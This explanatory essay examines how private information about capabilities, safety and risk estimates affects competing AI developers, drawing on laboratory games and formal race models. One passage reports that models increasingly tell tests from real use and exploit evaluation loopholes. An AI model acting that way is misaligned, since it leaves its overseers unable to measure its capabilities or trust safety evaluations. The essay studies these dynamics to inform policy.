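# Private information about capabilities and safety among AI competitors

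## What AI competitors know and what they hide

Private information is anything that one competitor knows and the others do not. Each company developing advanced AI systems knows more than its rivals about how well its unreleased systems perform, how carefully its staff have tested them and how dangerous those staff privately think they are. The governments that back or regulate these companies know part of this and keep secrets of their own. Economists call it asymmetric information when competitors, or a developer and its overseers, know different amounts about the same thing.

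Suppose a developer finishes testing a new model and finds that it is much better than any released model at breaking into computer networks. The developer has to decide whether to tell its government, its rivals, everyone, or nobody. A rival that learns how far behind it is might drop some of its own precautions to catch up. Or it might take the finding as a warning about the model it is training, and slow down. The right choice depends a good deal on which reaction is more likely, but that is hard to observe in the industry. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence, although their participants know far more about each other's situation than AI developers do.

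### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether a group will reach a shared target when every member suffers if the group misses it. Six players start with some money and decide in each of ten rounds how much to pay into a common account. If the account ends with at least half of the money the group started with, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings with a known probability. Each player is tempted to let the other five pay. Contributions rose when the probability of loss was high, but most groups still missed the target by a small margin, according to the summary in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because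 the players have paid nearly the full amount and still face the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a later version of the game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varying what the players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, with ten available at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each also had €20 in reserve to cover losses. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

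An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two. In the first, all ten players give 15 chips each, and each spends €6, collects €7.50 and goes home with €32.50. A player who gave nothing while the other nine gave 15 would save the €6, but the group would have only 135 chips, disaster would follow, and that player would go home with €22.75. In the second equilibrium, nobody gives anything and everyone goes home with €16. One player cannot reach 150 chips alone, so buying any would waste money. The group's problem is to coordinate on the first equilibrium, which leaves everyone better off.

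When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it, and in each of the two failures a single player gave much less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain (anywhere from €10 to €20). Cooperation broke down when the threshold itself was uncertain. When players knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, none of the ten groups avoided disaster, and average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77.

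The reason is that a player can now gain by holding back. The group needs 200 chips to be certain of safety, so each player must spend the full €11, and each then collects €10 and ends with €30. A player who gives only the ten cheap chips saves €10 but gives up €0.50 in chip income and raises the probability of disaster from zero to 10%, which adds an expected loss of €1.50. That player ends with €38 on average. Every player has the same incentive, so the good equilibrium disappears. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each member does better by not cooperating even though the group does best if everyone cooperates.

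By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. The chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back, and it lowers the probability of a €15 loss by 1 divided by the width of the range. So 15 divided by the width must be at least 0.95. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

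| Possible thresholds | What one expensive chip saves its buyer, on average | Groups that certainly avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | The whole €15, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

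As the theory predicts, the results change sharply between the second row and the third. The six groups in the second row that fell short of certain safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. This is rather discouraging for anyone who hopes that better risk research alone will make competitors careful, because research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed most of the uncertainty without saving any group.

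The pledges in the last column matter for disclosure because they are signals, meaning statements or actions from which people draw conclusions about something they cannot see. Before contributing, each player announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding personal contribution. In the 2012 experiment, the average pledge rose from 14.7 chips when the threshold was certain to 15.8 when it was uncertain, while actual contributions roughly halved. Anyone who judged the groups by their pledges would have ranked the failing ones above the successful ones.

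The players in these experiments shared much of their information. In Milinski and colleagues' game, everyone learned before each decision what each other member had paid in the previous round. Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw the pledges before they chose and the contributions only afterwards, but they all had the same prices and budget. They also had the same information about the threshold, and they all watched a volunteer spin the wheel that determined it. The range of possible thresholds was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that the others knew it, and so on. No player therefore had reason to suspect that another had a better estimate.

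Groups can miss an unknown threshold even when players see each other's contributions every round. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six, each with $40 to spend over ten rounds. Players could see everyone's pledges and payments. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. When players knew the threshold was $120, nine in ten groups paid enough. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three in ten reached $120. With a warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven in ten did, though with ten groups in each condition the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that got the warning reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety at an average of $22 per player.

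### Seeing what others do and seeing what they earn

Most of the evidence on the effect of visibility itself comes from simpler experiments called public goods games. Players divide their money between themselves and a common pot, which pays out equally to all. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player does best by giving nothing. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 published studies of such games, with 5,565 participants, and compared versions that gave players different information after each round.

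Players typically contributed around 40% of their money. Seeing what each group member had contributed raised that by about 6 percentage points, while seeing what each had earned lowered it by about 12 points. Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero without controlling for how much of each contribution comes back to the contributor. Leaving out the few games with unusually generous returns increases the drop from seeing earnings to 17 or 18 points, and that result doesn't depend on the controls. Knowing only the group's total contribution made no difference.

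Fiala and Suetens found a similar harm in 18 studies of market games, where the players are firms and cooperating means colluding against their customers. They offer several explanations but cannot tell which is right. The player with the highest earnings is usually the one who cooperated least, so players who copy the top earner cooperate less. Seeing others' earnings may also make people think more about money, or make inequality hard to ignore. The effect takes time to appear. In the first round, before anyone had seen a result, knowing that they would learn the others' earnings made no detectable difference to how players behaved.

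These results suggest that there are at least two kinds of transparency among AI developers, though people who argue for more of it tend to treat it as one thing. Learning that a rival has delayed a model for extra testing is like seeing a contribution. Learning about a rival's revenue or technical lead is closer to seeing earnings, and could have the opposite effect.

The analogy is loose, though, because none of these games has a threshold or a winner, and the players, unlike AI developers, cannot talk to each other. Fiala and Suetens mention one market experiment with communication in which visible profits produced more cooperation. Seeing what others do also does not help when they behave badly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players in a simulated AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development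 right after their opponent had done so. The 6-point effect is also small, and the meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?*, which covers a broader range of behaviour, likewise finds that being observed makes people only slightly more generous.

### Four things a developer can hide

AI developers lack nearly everything that the laboratory players shared. They start from unequal positions and do not know how unequal. They cannot see how much each rival has spent on safety. Nor do they know the threshold, which here would be the amount of precaution needed to prevent a disaster. They do not even agree on a range for it, because each has its own evidence and its own opinion.

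A company or a state may care very much if a rival gets to powerful AI first, whereas a student in Magdeburg lost nothing when a stranger went home with more money. Enmity measures how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the competitor does not mind who builds the system as long as it works. At 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than disaster, so it has nothing further to lose by gambling on its own unsafe system.

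Four hidden things deserve separate names, because people who demand "transparency" often have only one of them in mind.

A developer's capability is how far its systems and resources can take it towards winning the race. It includes unreleased models, computing power and unpublished methods. Formal models reduce it to a single number, x.

The safety level is how much precaution the developer takes. The models express it as s, the probability that the system works without disaster.

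A risk estimate is a developer's own belief about how likely its system, or any similar system, is to cause serious harm. Two developers can take the same precautions but have very different risk estimates, since one may be careful because it thinks the risk is high and the other because its customers insist.

Intention is what the developer plans to do next: release the model, hold it back, keep an agreement or break it.

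| | The developer | Its rivals | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Knows its test results and resources, but may miss abilities | Can test released models; must guess at the rest, or steal it | See what the developer shows them and what their own testers or spies find | Sees released products and published scores |
| Safety level | Knows its effort, not the resulting probability | See published policies | See published policies and whatever the law obliges developers to report | Sees published policies |
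| Risk estimate | Holds one, or several that conflict | Hear public remarks | Hear public remarks and private briefings | Hears public remarks |
| Intention | Knows its current plan, which may change | Have promises and past conduct to go on | Have promises, contracts and past conduct | Has promises and past conduct |

Information about capabilities leaks more than other private information. A rival can buy access to a released model and measure what it can do, and theft can reveal more. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies in a race. Theft of algorithmic secrets or of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was among the most common events across the games. A developer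 deciding whether to disclose a capability therefore has to consider that a well-resourced rival may already know about it, while its own government and the public may not.

Safety effort is harder to see from outside, because a model that had six months of testing can look much like one that had six days. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped write, counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks, so it is closer to a pledge to work on safety than to a contribution to it. Most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some practices.

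The players in Intelligence Rising often behaved as the sceptics would predict. Those who ran technology firms stressed safety when they spoke to governments but frequently gave it low priority inside the firm. When players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, deception was common and trust was hard to secure. This is weak evidence about real companies, because it rests on the recollections of three facilitators and the participants were playing a game that its designers built partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. It does show how readily people say one thing and do another when they take the role of a competitor.

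Risk estimates may be the most useful of the four to share, since rivals build similar systems by similar methods, and one developer's alarming result is probably evidence about everyone's models. They are also hard to extract, because benchmark scores are recorded but risk estimates are often just people's beliefs, and a company's chief executive and its safety researchers may believe quite different things.

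Outsiders have even less to examine when judging a developer's intentions. A developer can sincerely plan to wait and then change its mind when a competitor announces a release.

Telling each competitor a fact separately does not make it common knowledge. If a government privately tells three developers that a certain training method is dangerous, all three know this, but none knows that the other two know. Each may still expect the others to press ahead with the method, and so may press ahead itself. Announcing the same fact with all three in the room removes the fear that the others will press ahead because they are unaware of the danger. In the experiments, the screens made pledges common knowledge by showing every pledge to every player.

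### When the developer does not know either

Developers often know less about their own models than outsiders assume. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release. A developer that tells a regulator it found no dangerous capabilities may be wrong about the model without hiding anything.

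Capabilities are also uneven. A leading system can answer expert-level mathematics questions and then miscount the objects in a picture, so results in one area are a poor guide to results in another. Test results can also go out of date, because much of the recent improvement that Bengio and colleagues describe comes after a model's initial training, through further refinement for specific tasks or more computing power at the moment of use. A test in March measures the model as the developer ran it then, and the same weights may do better in June with more computing power behind each answer.

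In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Before release, the private information these companies held was inconclusive, because they had not established whether the models were safe or dangerous in this respect. A rival that heard "we could not rule it out" might take it as a serious warning, as routine caution, or as a boast about how capable the model was.

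The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is widest in the weeks or months before a model's release. The developer can test the model, use it in its own research and argue about it internally, while everyone else has to reason from the last model released. Outsiders don't learn of any incident in that period until somebody reports it. If the developer never releases the model, the gap can last indefinitely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect states and the public to always be catching up with the effects of the previous generation of systems, unless governments regulate the pace or invest in anticipating what comes next. They also warn that anyone who relies on public information probably has a limited or flawed picture. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting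 for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

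## Calculating what happens when capabilities become known

Unlike the laboratory games, an AI race has a winner, and the competitors start from different places. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of such a race to calculate how the risk of disaster changes when the competitors learn how capable they all are. *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and several later models extend it. People mostly remember the paper for the claim that competitors are safer when they know less, which the mathematics only partly supports.

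### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely and each draw independent of the others. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no possibility of disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

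Only the winner's system affects the outcome. It works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

The capability range, µ, determines how far a team can make up for lower capability by being reckless. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 4, that is a quarter of the capability gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions, provided the strongest keeps all of its own.

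Each team therefore weighs two effects of cutting its safety level by a small amount, ε, and in equilibrium these effects cancel. The cut makes the team more likely to win, and winning is worth es more than losing to a rival with the same safety level, because s − (1 − e)s = es. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway.

### Finding the safety levels

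Suppose first that nobody knows any capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, for an expected gain of es × ε/µ. The expected loss from the added disaster risk is ε × 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. The disaster risk is 1 − µ/(en), or zero at full safety.

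Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers can now compare their own models with their rivals' released ones, so they probably have at least a rough idea of where they stand.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level depends on x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a stronger team always ends up with a higher score, so a team wins when all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′, where s′ is the rate at which the safety level rises. A team that cuts its safety by ε therefore overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger. The probability that its strongest rival falls in that narrow band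 is (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹ times the band's width, ε/(1 − s′).

Multiplying this by es and setting it equal to the cost, ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, leaves

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

The solution is a straight line, s = x/K, where K = 1 + e(n − 1). Teams with a capability of K or more take full precautions. With two teams, K is 1 + e.

The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities x, which have density nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. It equals 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

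If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the leader and the laggard, here the second-strongest team. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can let the leader win, for an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. It can also undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Undercutting is worthwhile only if es is greater than Δ. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e.

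*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. While the gap is smaller than e, this makes the laggard's score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful. When enmity is 1, the laggard takes no precautions and still doesn't win.

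The gap Δ has density n(µ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. When µ is below e, averaging 1 − Δ/e over this density gives a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is above e, some gaps are wide enough for full safety, and the formula has the additional term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). For two teams, the risk in this second case simplifies to e/µ − e²/(3µ²).

### Two teams

The formulas give these disaster risks for a race between two teams.

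| Enmity e | Capability range µ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The last two columns matter most for deciding whether to disclose a capability, because developers already know something about themselves and no policy will remove that knowledge.

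These are averages over many possible races, and making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk in a particular race. For example, in a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, a leader with capability 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 if capabilities are private, so the disaster risk is 25% whatever the rival's capability. If capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on the gap between the teams. A rival with capability 1.2 leaves a gap of 0.3, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If the rival's capability is only 0.3, the gap is 1.2, so the leader can take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

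In a two-team race, publicity makes the race safer if the laggard's capability is less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's. With e = 1, the laggard has to be less than half as capable as the leader, and with e = 0.5, less than two-thirds. This rule applies only if the leader's capability is below 1 + e. A stronger leader would already have taken full precautions while capabilities were private, so publicity can't make it safer and might encourage a close rival to try to overtake it.

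Publicity looks worse as the capability range µ grows because risk falls more slowly with public information than with private information. With private information, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ for n teams, or 1/µ² for two. With public information, even a very strong leader cuts its precautions if the laggard is close behind, and the probability of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ. At maximum enmity, doubling µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter with private information, but only to a little over half with public information.

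Lowering enmity reduces the private risk less than the public risk. The public risk depends only on the ratio of µ to e, so halving enmity reduces it as much as doubling the capability range does, and the last column is the same in both halves of the table. When capabilities are private and enmity is low, strong and weak teams have similar scores, and a team that is slightly too careful could lose to one that is much weaker and much less careful. Each team cuts its precautions partly to prevent this. Teams that can see each other's capabilities have less reason to worry about it.

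### When publicity is the worse case

For two teams the turning point is easy to calculate if µ is at least 1 + e. The private risk is then (1 + e)²/(3µ²) and the public risk is e/µ − e²/(3µ²). Multiplying both by 3µ² shows that the public risk is higher when 3eµ − e² is greater than (1 + e)², or

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

(The 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues prints a cube in place of the first square, which does not follow from the formulas.)

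At e = 0.5 the turning point is about µ = 1.67, so in the table publicity lowers the risk at µ = 1 and raises it at µ = 2. At e = 0.1 the turning point is about 4.07. If enmity is above roughly 0.62, any µ of at least 1 + e is past the turning point. At maximum enmity, publicity makes no difference to the risk up to µ = 1 and raises it beyond that.

The size of publicity's effect matters as well as its direction. At e = 0.1, publicity lowers the disaster risk from 39% to 10% when µ = 1, and raises it from 0.4% to 1% when µ = 10. A government that was confident enmity was this low, but had no idea about µ, would have a fairly good case for publicity, because it helps most where the danger is greatest. If the competitors were bitter enemies, the government would have no such case, at least in this model.

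In their section on "the curse of too much information", Armstrong and colleagues point out that public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low. The common summary that more information always makes a race more dangerous is therefore wrong, although it comes from the paper's own abstract, which states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The race is never more dangerous when nobody knows any capability than when information is private or public.

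Where publicity does raise the risk, it is an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term for risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The usual examples are instructions, such as those for making a pathogen, but here a team becomes less careful just from learning that a rival is close.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability range (µ) and enmity (e) are both low, and keeping that information secret when either is higher. This advice is hard to apply because there is no obvious way to measure µ or e for real developers. The model also gives every team the same enmity, though enmity may differ between pairs of rivals.

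### Adding more teams

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but not when information is private and µ is high. These are the risks at an enmity of 0.5 as the number of teams rises from two to five.

| Capability range µ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.72 | 0.42 → 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.44 | 0.23 → 0.45 |
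| 4 | 0 → 0 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.27 |

When nobody knows any capability, a team in a crowded race has less to lose by cutting its precautions, because it would probably not have won anyway. When all capabilities are public, crowding is a problem because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

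When capabilities are private, going from two teams to five has two opposing effects. A team of any given capability takes less care when it has more rivals, since K rises from 1.5 to 3. But the best of five teams is usually stronger than the best of two, and stronger teams take more care. The second effect is larger once µ is above about 3.8. The risk is then under 6% with either number of teams, so this is a weak argument for having more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues think it more useful to encourage teams to merge, and note that splitting a team would help only if the halves could forget each other's capabilities.

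*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In it, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the paper's "conditional doom risk" rises.

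### How much depends on the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. This makes it dangerous for a team to be close behind, because a tiny cut in precautions can decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this assumption strong and find that public information becomes safer than private information when luck matters enough.

Capabilities are also fixed before the race starts, and each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can speed up or slow down for years while they watch each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model by Stafford and coauthors in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high, the opposite of the result here. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is a related paper about when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In that paper,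 if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off deploying unless it catches up.

Watching a rival over time can also make restraint possible. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns of the other's stopping too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

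Faster detection is not always better, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might be the type that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. Greater transparency can then eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further increase restores it.

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to the decision that a developer with an unreleased model faces. In it, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster is zero as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. The firms can keep to that limit if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a violation.

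Hidden progress weakens this threat. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of development, and a firm's internal models stay secret for six months. A firm that breaks the pace can race for those six months before its rival finds out, gaining a lead equal to three months of development at top speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can hold the pace only if the delay is shorter than some limit. If the risk is low enough, they race regardless of the delay, and if it is high enough, they can hold the pace regardless of the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who tracks their research. Even then, the firms might still race, because both racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

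So the same fact can have opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In the one-shot race, a competitor that learns its rival's capability learns only the rival's current position, and a narrow gap is a reason to cut precautions. Regular reports of the same number would show how fast the rival is moving, and each competitor could make its own restraint depend on that. A government that publishes one alarming comparison of two developers should probably expect something more like the one-shot race, while regular measurements that both developers have agreed to are closer to the model with repeated reports.

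The model also compares races in which everyone's capability is public with races in which everyone's is private. In practice, one developer can reveal its capability while its rivals hide theirs, and it can choose when to do so. A leader that knew the size of its lead would want to publish a wide one, which allows it to be careful, and hide a narrow one. Its rivals might then start to take silence as a sign that they are close behind.

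Finally, the teams cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the same race. The teams promise in advance that the winner will donate a share τ of the prize to good causes. The losers value those donations more than the winner's profits, so losing is less bad for them. If d is enmity towards the donations, measured on the same scale as e, the pledge multiplies effective enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

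With µ = 2 and public capabilities, the two bitter enemies faced a 42% risk of disaster. If both pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (d = 0.2), effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56 and the risk falls to 25%. Each team's expected payoff, averaged over all possible capabilities, rises from 0.29 to 0.49, so both would want to sign before they knew who was ahead. Bova and colleagues find that such pledges often remain attractive after the teams learn each other's capabilities. They did not analyse the case where each team knows only its own capability when it signs, because a pledge would then also signal something about the team that made it.

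The contract may be hard to enforce, because a company that wins a race to transformative AI could be powerful enough to ignore it, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. But some agreements don't rely on courts. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes self-enforcing pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such pacts are hard to negotiate if neither side knows what the other has. Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that the secrecy they recommend between hostile teams can hinder trust, making it harder for those teams to reach the agreements they need.

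## How much a small lead counts

Real research is less predictable than Armstrong and colleagues' race, because a developer with slightly better AI models can still pick the wrong approach and lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues (online 2023, print 2024) include luck in their model of the race. They conclude that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance almost always wins it. Part of that conclusion rests on a faulty formula, but the model still shows why decisiveness matters when deciding whether to disclose a capability.

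### Letting luck into the race

Two teams have scores k₁ and k₂, calculated as before. The first team wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss and neither team gains anything by cutting its precautions. If m is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in the original race. For values in between, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead.

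| Decisiveness m | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A team that drops all its precautions gets a lead of 1 over an equally capable rival that keeps all of its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

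When two rival teams know they are equally capable, a higher m can lead both to take fewer precautions. Near a tie, cutting the safety level s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is es × mε/4. The team would have won half the time anyway, so the added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em), and both teams choose full safety if m is at most 2/e. With e = 0.9, they take full precautions until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

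### Close rivals and distant rivals

Rivals that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut their precautions if they find they are close. Luck changes the size of both effects.

The table below takes the previous section's two races, in which the leader's capability is 1.5 and enmity is 1, and adds luck.

| Decisiveness m | Risk if the rival's capability is 1.2 | Risk if the rival's capability is 0.3 |
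|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 70% | 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 8% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% |

Luck makes the close race much safer because cutting precautions no longer guarantees a win. It makes the unequal race slightly more dangerous. The leader still takes full precautions at all three values of m, but the laggard does not, and the laggard now sometimes wins by luck. Revealing a wide gap is therefore a little less reassuring than in the original model.

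### Is there a turning point at m = 6?

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races to find out which effect is larger on average, using a capability range µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In these races, publicity raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it below that.

Their explanation is that risk falls faster as m falls when capabilities are public. Most of the danger then comes from near ties, where lowering m does most to reduce the temptation to cut precautions. When capabilities are private, the typical winner is some way ahead, so a modest fall in m barely changes its chance of winning, and teams become more careful only slowly.

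The argument is plausible, but the article's formula for private information is wrong when luck matters. Suppose the capability range shrinks almost to zero. Every team then has the same capability and knows it, so the safety level should be 2/(em) under any information rule. The article's formula for teams that know no capabilities gives this answer. At an enmity of 1, however, its formula for private information gives 2 ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m, which is roughly 30% below the correct 2/m. The private-information formula calculates a team's chance of winning from capability and luck alone, and omits that weaker teams take fewer precautions to make up the difference.

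Solving the race numerically with those precautions included lowers the private risk at m = 6 from about 44% to about 36%.

| Decisiveness m | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 14% | about 18% |
| 6 | about 36% | about 44% |
| Infinite | 49% | 49% |

At these settings, private information is safer at both m = 3 and m = 6, and the turning point at 6 disappears. There may still be a turning point at other values of µ and e. Public information can still be safer when µ and e are both low, for the reason given in the previous section.

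The finding that decisive races are more dangerous still holds. Lowering m from 6 to 3 cuts the risk by more than half under either rule, while switching between the rules changes it by at most 8 points. A government would probably do more good by making a small lead count for less, if it could, than by getting its disclosure policy exactly right.

Beliefs about decisiveness can do harm even when they are false. The model assumes that both teams know m, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut its precautions just because it thinks its rival believes m is high. They warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk this way. When a developer tells its government that whoever gets there first will win everything, it is making a claim about m, and that claim could be more dangerous than the benchmark scores that come with it.

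### Ignorance and the loser's precautions

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, even when luck plays a part, keeping teams ignorant of their own capability never raises the risk compared with letting each team privately know its own. At µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 6, the risk is about 5% if no team knows any team's capability, compared with about 36% if each knows its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, whereas a team that knows nothing has an even chance of being the stronger one and doesn't want to spoil a race it may be winning. This is hard to turn into policy, because a developer needs to test its models to make them safe, and the tests also show how capable they are.

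A developer that eventually loses can also cause a disaster along the way, for example by testing a dangerous system, but the model so far counts only the winner's precautions. An extension gives the winner's safety level a weight of γ (between 0.5 and 1) in the overall probability of success, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team's safety level is its level in the original model multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless full safety is still worthwhile.

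With the same numbers as before, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety level from 0.95 to 0.52 and raises the risk from 5% to 48%. Each team's precautions slow only that team, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival. The loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful team, so giving its choices more weight adds to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises under all three information rules as the loser's precautions count for more. A regulator that collects safety information only from the leading developer could therefore miss much of the danger.

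### How close AI developers are

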